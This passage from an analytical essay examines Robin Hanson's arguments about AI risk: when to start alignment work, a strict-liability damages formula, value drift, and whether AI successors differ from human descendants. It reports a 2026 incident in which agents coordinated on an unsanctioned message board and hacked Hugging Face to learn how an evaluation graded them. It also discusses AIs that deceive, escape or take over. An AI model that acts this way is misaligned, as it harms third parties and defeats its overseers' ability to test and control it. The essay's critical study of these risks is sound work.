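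Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, questioned this in an online exchange with Hanson. Dai thought that the safest ways of aligning AI might require answers to hard philosophical problems, and that these could take a century even if people started at once. In that case, starting with only ten years' warning would be hopeless. Dai also doubted that waiting saves anything useful, because alignment research was short of talented people, not money, and having them do other work now would not provide more of them later.

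Hanson answered that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time. He doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to become possible once people could see the actual systems. Others in the discussion disagreed about time, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Hanson's rule fits work that people can divide up, such as testing many versions of a product, much better than it fits a problem that needs a new idea.

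Dai argued that the warning signs might already have appeared. Hanson wanted a few people to keep watch, but said human-level AI "isn't remotely close". Christiano had estimated about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and about a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them.

The case for waiting depends heavily on that forecast. Hanson himself told AI Impacts that it makes sense to build up a field shortly before people need it, so the question is how soon they will need this one. The comparison to the year 1500 works if powerful AI is centuries away and nobody knows what it will look like, but it is a poor one when companies already sell AI agents that researchers can study. Anyone who sees even a modest chance of powerful AI within twenty years has reason to start now on the problems that will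 take a long time to solve.

### Liability

Hanson has proposed one precaution for the present. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* (2023), he looked for a policy that would help a lot if foom was likely and have few drawbacks if it wasn't. He expected many near misses for every AI that kills everyone, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, or one that escapes its owners but can't do much damage. He argued that if courts punished the owners of such AIs severely, other owners would work to prevent near misses, which should also make the worst case less likely.

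Most accidents lead to damages only if someone was careless. For unfamiliar dangers such as dynamite or pet tigers, where courts can't easily judge how much care is enough, the law uses strict liability, which makes owners pay even if they were careful. Hanson would apply strict liability to some harms from AI and require insurance large enough to cover the damages. He would set them by a formula:

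D = (M + H) × F^N

Here *D* is the damages and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose *M*, a fixed amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
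- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole from others

Suppose an AI does $10 million of harm, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. The owner owes $11 million if none of the conditions are met, $88 million if three are, and about $2.8 billion if all eight are. Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide.

No court can collect damages after human extinction, so the scheme can work only through smaller harms that actually occur and have the same causes as the catastrophe. An AI that tried to escape at its first chance would probably produce many near misses, but one that behaved well until it was sure to win might produce none, leaving insurers with nothing to base their prices on. Hanson also told a questioner that an owner owes nothing until someone is actually harmed, so a takeover attempt that failed harmlessly would cost the AI's owner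 nothing.

The investor Peter McCluskey first thought the liability proposal amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but later came to prefer it to a ban. In a post also called *Foom Liability*, McCluskey (2023) guessed that liability would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, because some accidents would cost more than any company could pay. But he worried more about a reckless company that underestimated the danger than about one that knowingly ran a 5% risk of killing everyone. The reckless company might still listen to an insurer who saw a 5% chance of it starting a minor war.

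McCluskey wanted the most ambitious AI companies to carry $10–100 billion of insurance. He gave the plan a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, which he considered large given the stakes. He thought the most likely result, at 55%, was an incomplete ban that would delay powerful AI by one to five years and leave more of the work to reckless developers. The plan would also need an international agreement, because some countries might allow insurers that could never pay.

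Others have developed the legal side. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, proposed changing the law so that people could sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, used principal-agent economics to analyse who might be liable when people delegate work to AI. Liability seems well suited to cases where one company's AI damages another company, but it is at best an indirect deterrent against extinction.

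### The agents of 2026

In March 2023, Hanson made two testable claims about AI. He wrote that the transition to an AI economy would probably last about a decade, and that this was plenty of time for standard testing to reveal any misalignment. He also wrote that chatbots were "especially unlike" the AIs people feared, which would improve themselves, act on their own plans over a very broad range of tasks and hide their intentions.

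The description of chatbots was fair but soon went out of date. Scott Alexander explains why in *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Early language models could answer questions but couldn't carry out complex tasks. Companies wanted agents, so they added training in coding, hacking and games that rewarded success. Alexander argues that this training gives a system goals of its own.

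Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the agents as wanting to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This is a problem for Hanson's claim about testing, because a test is much less informative if the system taking it can access the grading. It also resembles Christiano's fear that AIs would game the standards people set for them, though cheating on a test falls far short of seeking power.

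But people did notice, and OpenAI let the three investigators work on its premises for six days, studying a real failure instead of an imagined one. METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This is close to Hanson's recommendation to learn control from systems in use. There is plenty to learn from, since METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

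The attack fits less well with Hanson's claim that one owner's loss of control is no special threat to others, because Hugging Face did not own the agents that broke into it. His answer for bystanders is liability, and he designed his formula for limited harms like this one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most scared by how the agents communicated and how selflessly they behaved. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) wrote that he had become much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines. The incident is good evidence that many agents can go wrong together, which the example of the 1,000 ventures depends on. It is weaker evidence for a coalition of all AIs against humans, because these agents came from one company and Hanson's doubts were mainly about AIs that serve different owners.

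The economist Joshua Gans had also argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm. After reading the investigators' report, he concluded in *It's worse* (2026) that the time to act had come, much sooner than he had imagined, and that there were no good options. In 2023 Hanson advised working harder on controls once people could see "concrete serious control problems", and the Hugging Face attack looks like one. The attack does not settle Hanson's separate objection to slowing progress.

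It is harder to say how much time remains. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Hanson's approach needs several more warning shots, each small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from.

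## Whether misaligned AI differs from ordinary change in values

Hanson argues that a world run by AIs with their own values, which people never learned to control well, would be less unusual than it sounds, because human descendants were always going to have their own values too. His 2023 argument relies on human culture being plastic and on the pace of change in technology, the economy and culture rising more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, value drift, the change in what people or their successors care about over generations, will soon produce descendants who are "unaligned" with us, and some of them may be alive and more powerful than us within our lifetimes.

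At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring a thousand years' worth of change. Fifty years would bring 2,500 years' worth, so someone who was thirty when the speed-up began could see more change by the age of eighty than the world has seen since Aristotle.

Hanson says values will change rapidly even if we ignore AI, but that is doubtful because his prediction relies on an expected speed-up in growth. The growth curves do not show what would cause the speed-up, and the mechanism he offers is machines that do people's work, whether ems or other AI. Without such machines, culture might keep changing at today's pace. Someone who dislikes rapid change in values would then have good reason to worry about AI in particular.

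Hanson also listed three ways foom differs from this default future: the descendants are machines, the change is implausibly fast, and a single AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader objected that he had not highlighted the death of all humans as a difference.

Hanson's premises support the claim that our successors' values will differ from ours, but they don't establish whether a world run on those values would contain anything we would care about, or whether the successors would kill people who are already alive.

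### Three kinds of successor

Our great-grandchildren might reject marriage, live mostly in virtual worlds and regard our politics as barbaric. Even with values so different from ours, they would probably still love their friends, enjoy jokes and hate pain, so most of us would think their lives worth living. They would also have little reason to kill their great-grandparents. Hanson asks how sure anyone can be of that once culture is changing much faster.

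An em starts with the values of the person whose brain it copies, and in his Quillette essay Hanson calls ems far more "human" than other kinds of AI. They might not stay that way for long, because an em that thought a thousand times faster than a person would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Ems could also leave biological people poor or dead if the law stopped protecting those people, even while living lives we would value. This case supports Hanson's view that what a mind is made of matters little, but it also shows that a future can contain much of value and still be a disaster for people living now.

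A paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, might kill everyone without any hostility. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had objected to Yudkowsky and Soares that existing AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz answered in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that their argument assumes only indifference, since humans destroy many things they don't hate, and some they like, because those things are in the way. Even if the paperclip maximizer spared the Earth and turned everything else it could reach into paperclips, nearly all of the future would be worthless to us.

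Hanson's premises fit the great-grandchildren well and the ems fairly well, but not the paperclip maximizer. Human cultures have varied enormously, but no society has ever cared only about one kind of object. Hanson's main reply is that AIs won't either.

### Othering

In the Quillette essay, Hanson argues that if AIs are going to be roughly like us, fearing them more than our own descendants looks like prejudice. He describes "othering" as presenting a united front against a group by refusing to trade, negotiate or exchange ideas with its members as people would among themselves. He thinks the last few centuries have shown that bringing enemies into our world through trade usually works better. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* reproduces a passage from a year before that essay, in which he likened worries about AI to worries about admitting too many foreigners or letting the young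 question too many traditions.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructed Hanson's argument as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect, so he concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

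Carlsmith answered that people like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't object to minds made of silicon. He added that some differences justify fear. If someone who likes murder is about to gain power, parents may reasonably try to stop him from killing their babies. Ethics has to draw lines somewhere, he argued, because we need to explain why it is fine to eat apples but not babies.

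The charge of othering therefore adds little to Hanson's case. Fearing AIs more than future humans isn't prejudice if AIs are more dangerous, and if they aren't, the extra fear is a mistake whatever its motive.

A commenter thought the essay had left out Hanson's doubt that AIs would form a single coalition. Clever people, by analogy, could band together against everyone else, but they have diverse interests and don't see themselves as a group. Another commenter replied that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs are reliably aligned with humans.

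### Fragile value

Yudkowsky answered a version of the prejudice charge long before Hanson made it. *Value is Fragile* (2009) opens with an imaginary critic who would welcome a galaxy of beings nothing like us and calls Yudkowsky bigoted for objecting. Yudkowsky replied that he did not object, and that if things went well he expected a civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand. He claimed instead that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to improve them.

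He gave three examples of minds with most of our values but one part missing:

- A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that valued only feelings might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either.
- A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was not sure this was possible.

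Yudkowsky argued that a very intelligent mind that lacked a human value, such as the desire for novelty, would have no reason to adopt it. Any efficient agent explores for a while because it might find something better, but most would then settle on the best option they had found and repeat it. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and so is wanting the future to be wonderfully strange. People who call that wish for strangeness cosmopolitan are still relying on a human value.

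These examples show that a mind could lose one value and make the future worthless, but not how often training would produce such a mind. Yudkowsky accepted that some losses would do less damage.

Hanson replied most fully in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his summary, they argue that training reveals little about what an AI will want once it is far more powerful, just as natural selection gave little hint that humans would like ice cream or contraception. They also argue that most of the things such an AI might want would lead it to kill us, and that happy minds are so rare that it probably wouldn't be one. Hanson objected that this reasoning would condemn all changed descendants, including human ones, because selection or training will shape them too and they will be more powerful than whoever stays the same.

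He particularly doubted that joy is rare, that an AI's past training predicts nothing about what it will later want, and that people must exert all their influence at the start. He thought there might instead be a long period in which people could observe AIs' behaviour and reward what they liked.

One commenter compared good futures to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will make it fail, but engineers who understand the engine can improve it. Similarly, the commenter argued, good futures come from beings who care about good things and deliberately make others who care about them too.

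This shows that Yudkowsky's argument does not condemn all change. But it separates human descendants from AIs only if people steer their own culture much as engineers steer a design, and Hanson denies that they do. A better reason for optimism about the great-grandchildren is that they would inherit human brains, which feel pain, boredom and affection in any culture. Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares thought culture mattered little compared with DNA, whereas he thought it made people nearly as malleable as AIs. But all his evidence about culture comes from people, whose brains are almost the same, so it is a poor guide to how far values could change in a mind without a human brain.

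Hanson can still argue that AIs inherit enough from us through their design. In the Quillette essay he wrote that developers would design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into human jobs, and that makers and customers would roughly choose the AIs' values. Carlsmith thought this moved too quickly from fitting into the human economy to having human-like values; an AI might perform a human role well without sharing human aims.

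LessWrong readers of the Quillette essay disagreed about whether anyone can choose an AI's values even roughly. One thought current technology came nowhere close to allowing this. Another pointed out that GPT-4 behaved much more as people wanted after training on human feedback, but acknowledged that it might be deceiving everyone.

Commenters on a copy of Hanson's review also disagreed over how predictable the results of training are. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and something new that closely resembles sugar will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation doesn't seem to work for poetry, monasticism or peacocks' tails, which suggests that what a mind ends up wanting is unpredictable, possibly in dangerous ways.

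The Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. No customer wanted agents that would break into another company to learn how a test was scored. But one might also expect training that rewards scores to produce an interest in them.

### The ancient Greeks

Carlsmith pointed out that if human values will drift until our descendants' world is worthless to us, as Hanson claims, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over human values, not a reason to relax about AI.

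Hanson replied by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to keep their descendants Greek. Carlsmith thought this was the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of the process that gave them theirs. He thought a better test was whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards.

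Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed. His view seems to imply that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should accept descendants who would horrify us in the same way. Carlsmith doubted that the Greeks would be so horrified, but shared some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling the values of later generations.

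### Law and property

Hanson also argued, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots that respected their property, even if those robots didn't share human values. He described asking his students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted weak, short-lived ones with low status, which he compared to choosing a country to move to because its people were short and sickly. He thought someone choosing where to retire would want low prices, familiar people and safety from theft, and would care much less about the locals' answers to a survey of values.

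Growth makes this more attractive. If the economy doubled every three months, it would be 256 times as large after two years. If humans' share fell from 100% to 1% over that time, they would still have about two and a half times as much as before.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson argued that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, not because they are kind. Working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their savings, but this would be hard to coordinate, and those who started it might become the next victims. He also advised against enslaving AIs that might resent it. Because AIs are easy to copy, their wages would stay near subsistence, so freeing them would cost owners little. For people who own few assets, he suggested insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs.

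The comparison with retirees leaves out workers' personal interest in protecting pensions, which they have because they expect to grow old, whereas no AI expects to become human. Hanson's argument also depends on AIs using the same law with us as they use among themselves, but colonial settlers often respected one another's property while taking land from the people already there. Carlsmith similarly thought Hanson was too quick to assume that legal incentives would still protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power.

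Hanson concedes that a peaceful retirement is "far from assured." This is a large concession, because the plan depends on property rights surviving the kind of change he predicts.

### Cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has come to see changes in values as dangerous in themselves, a problem he calls cultural drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes a mechanism similar to the evolution of species. Some norms are hard for one person to change alone, so they improve mainly when whole cultures compete. This competition works best with many small cultures. But hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, the economy has been changing fast, and admired activists have pushed for changes that have little to do with helping a culture survive. As a result, harmful norms can spread with little to correct them.

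According to Faggella in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that the present world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor unless it changes course radically.

Hanson has proposed several remedies. *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* argues for more capitalism, because culture seems to evolve healthily in the areas capitalism already drives, such as technology and commerce. In *The End of Culture* (2026), he favours steering culture deliberately, which would require learning to manage it, building more competent governments and persuading people to value adaptation more. He admits that most people hate the idea of letting capitalism run everything, including fertility and government.

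AI offers a way around that resistance, because people seem more willing to let capitalism run the world of AIs. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that competition among AIs could end drift if human-level AI or ems arrive before civilisation falls. He sees two obstacles. People might love AIs so much that they protect them from capitalism, or fear them so much that they force AIs to follow human culture, which most alignment researchers would call a safeguard.

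This is partly consistent with his earlier calm. He never promised that change would be pleasant, and he now judges cultures by whether they can survive and spread, not by how closely they resemble ours. By that test, strange descendants who thrive do better than familiar ones who die out. But his attitude to control has shifted. In 2023 he feared that frightened voters would stop change, and by 2026 he wanted people to adopt new values and governments to steer culture.

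The remedy also raises again the question of what successors' values are worth. A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson could answer that law would protect people's property, but adaptiveness alone would not protect it, since even a paperclip maximizer that spread across the galaxy would be extremely adaptive.
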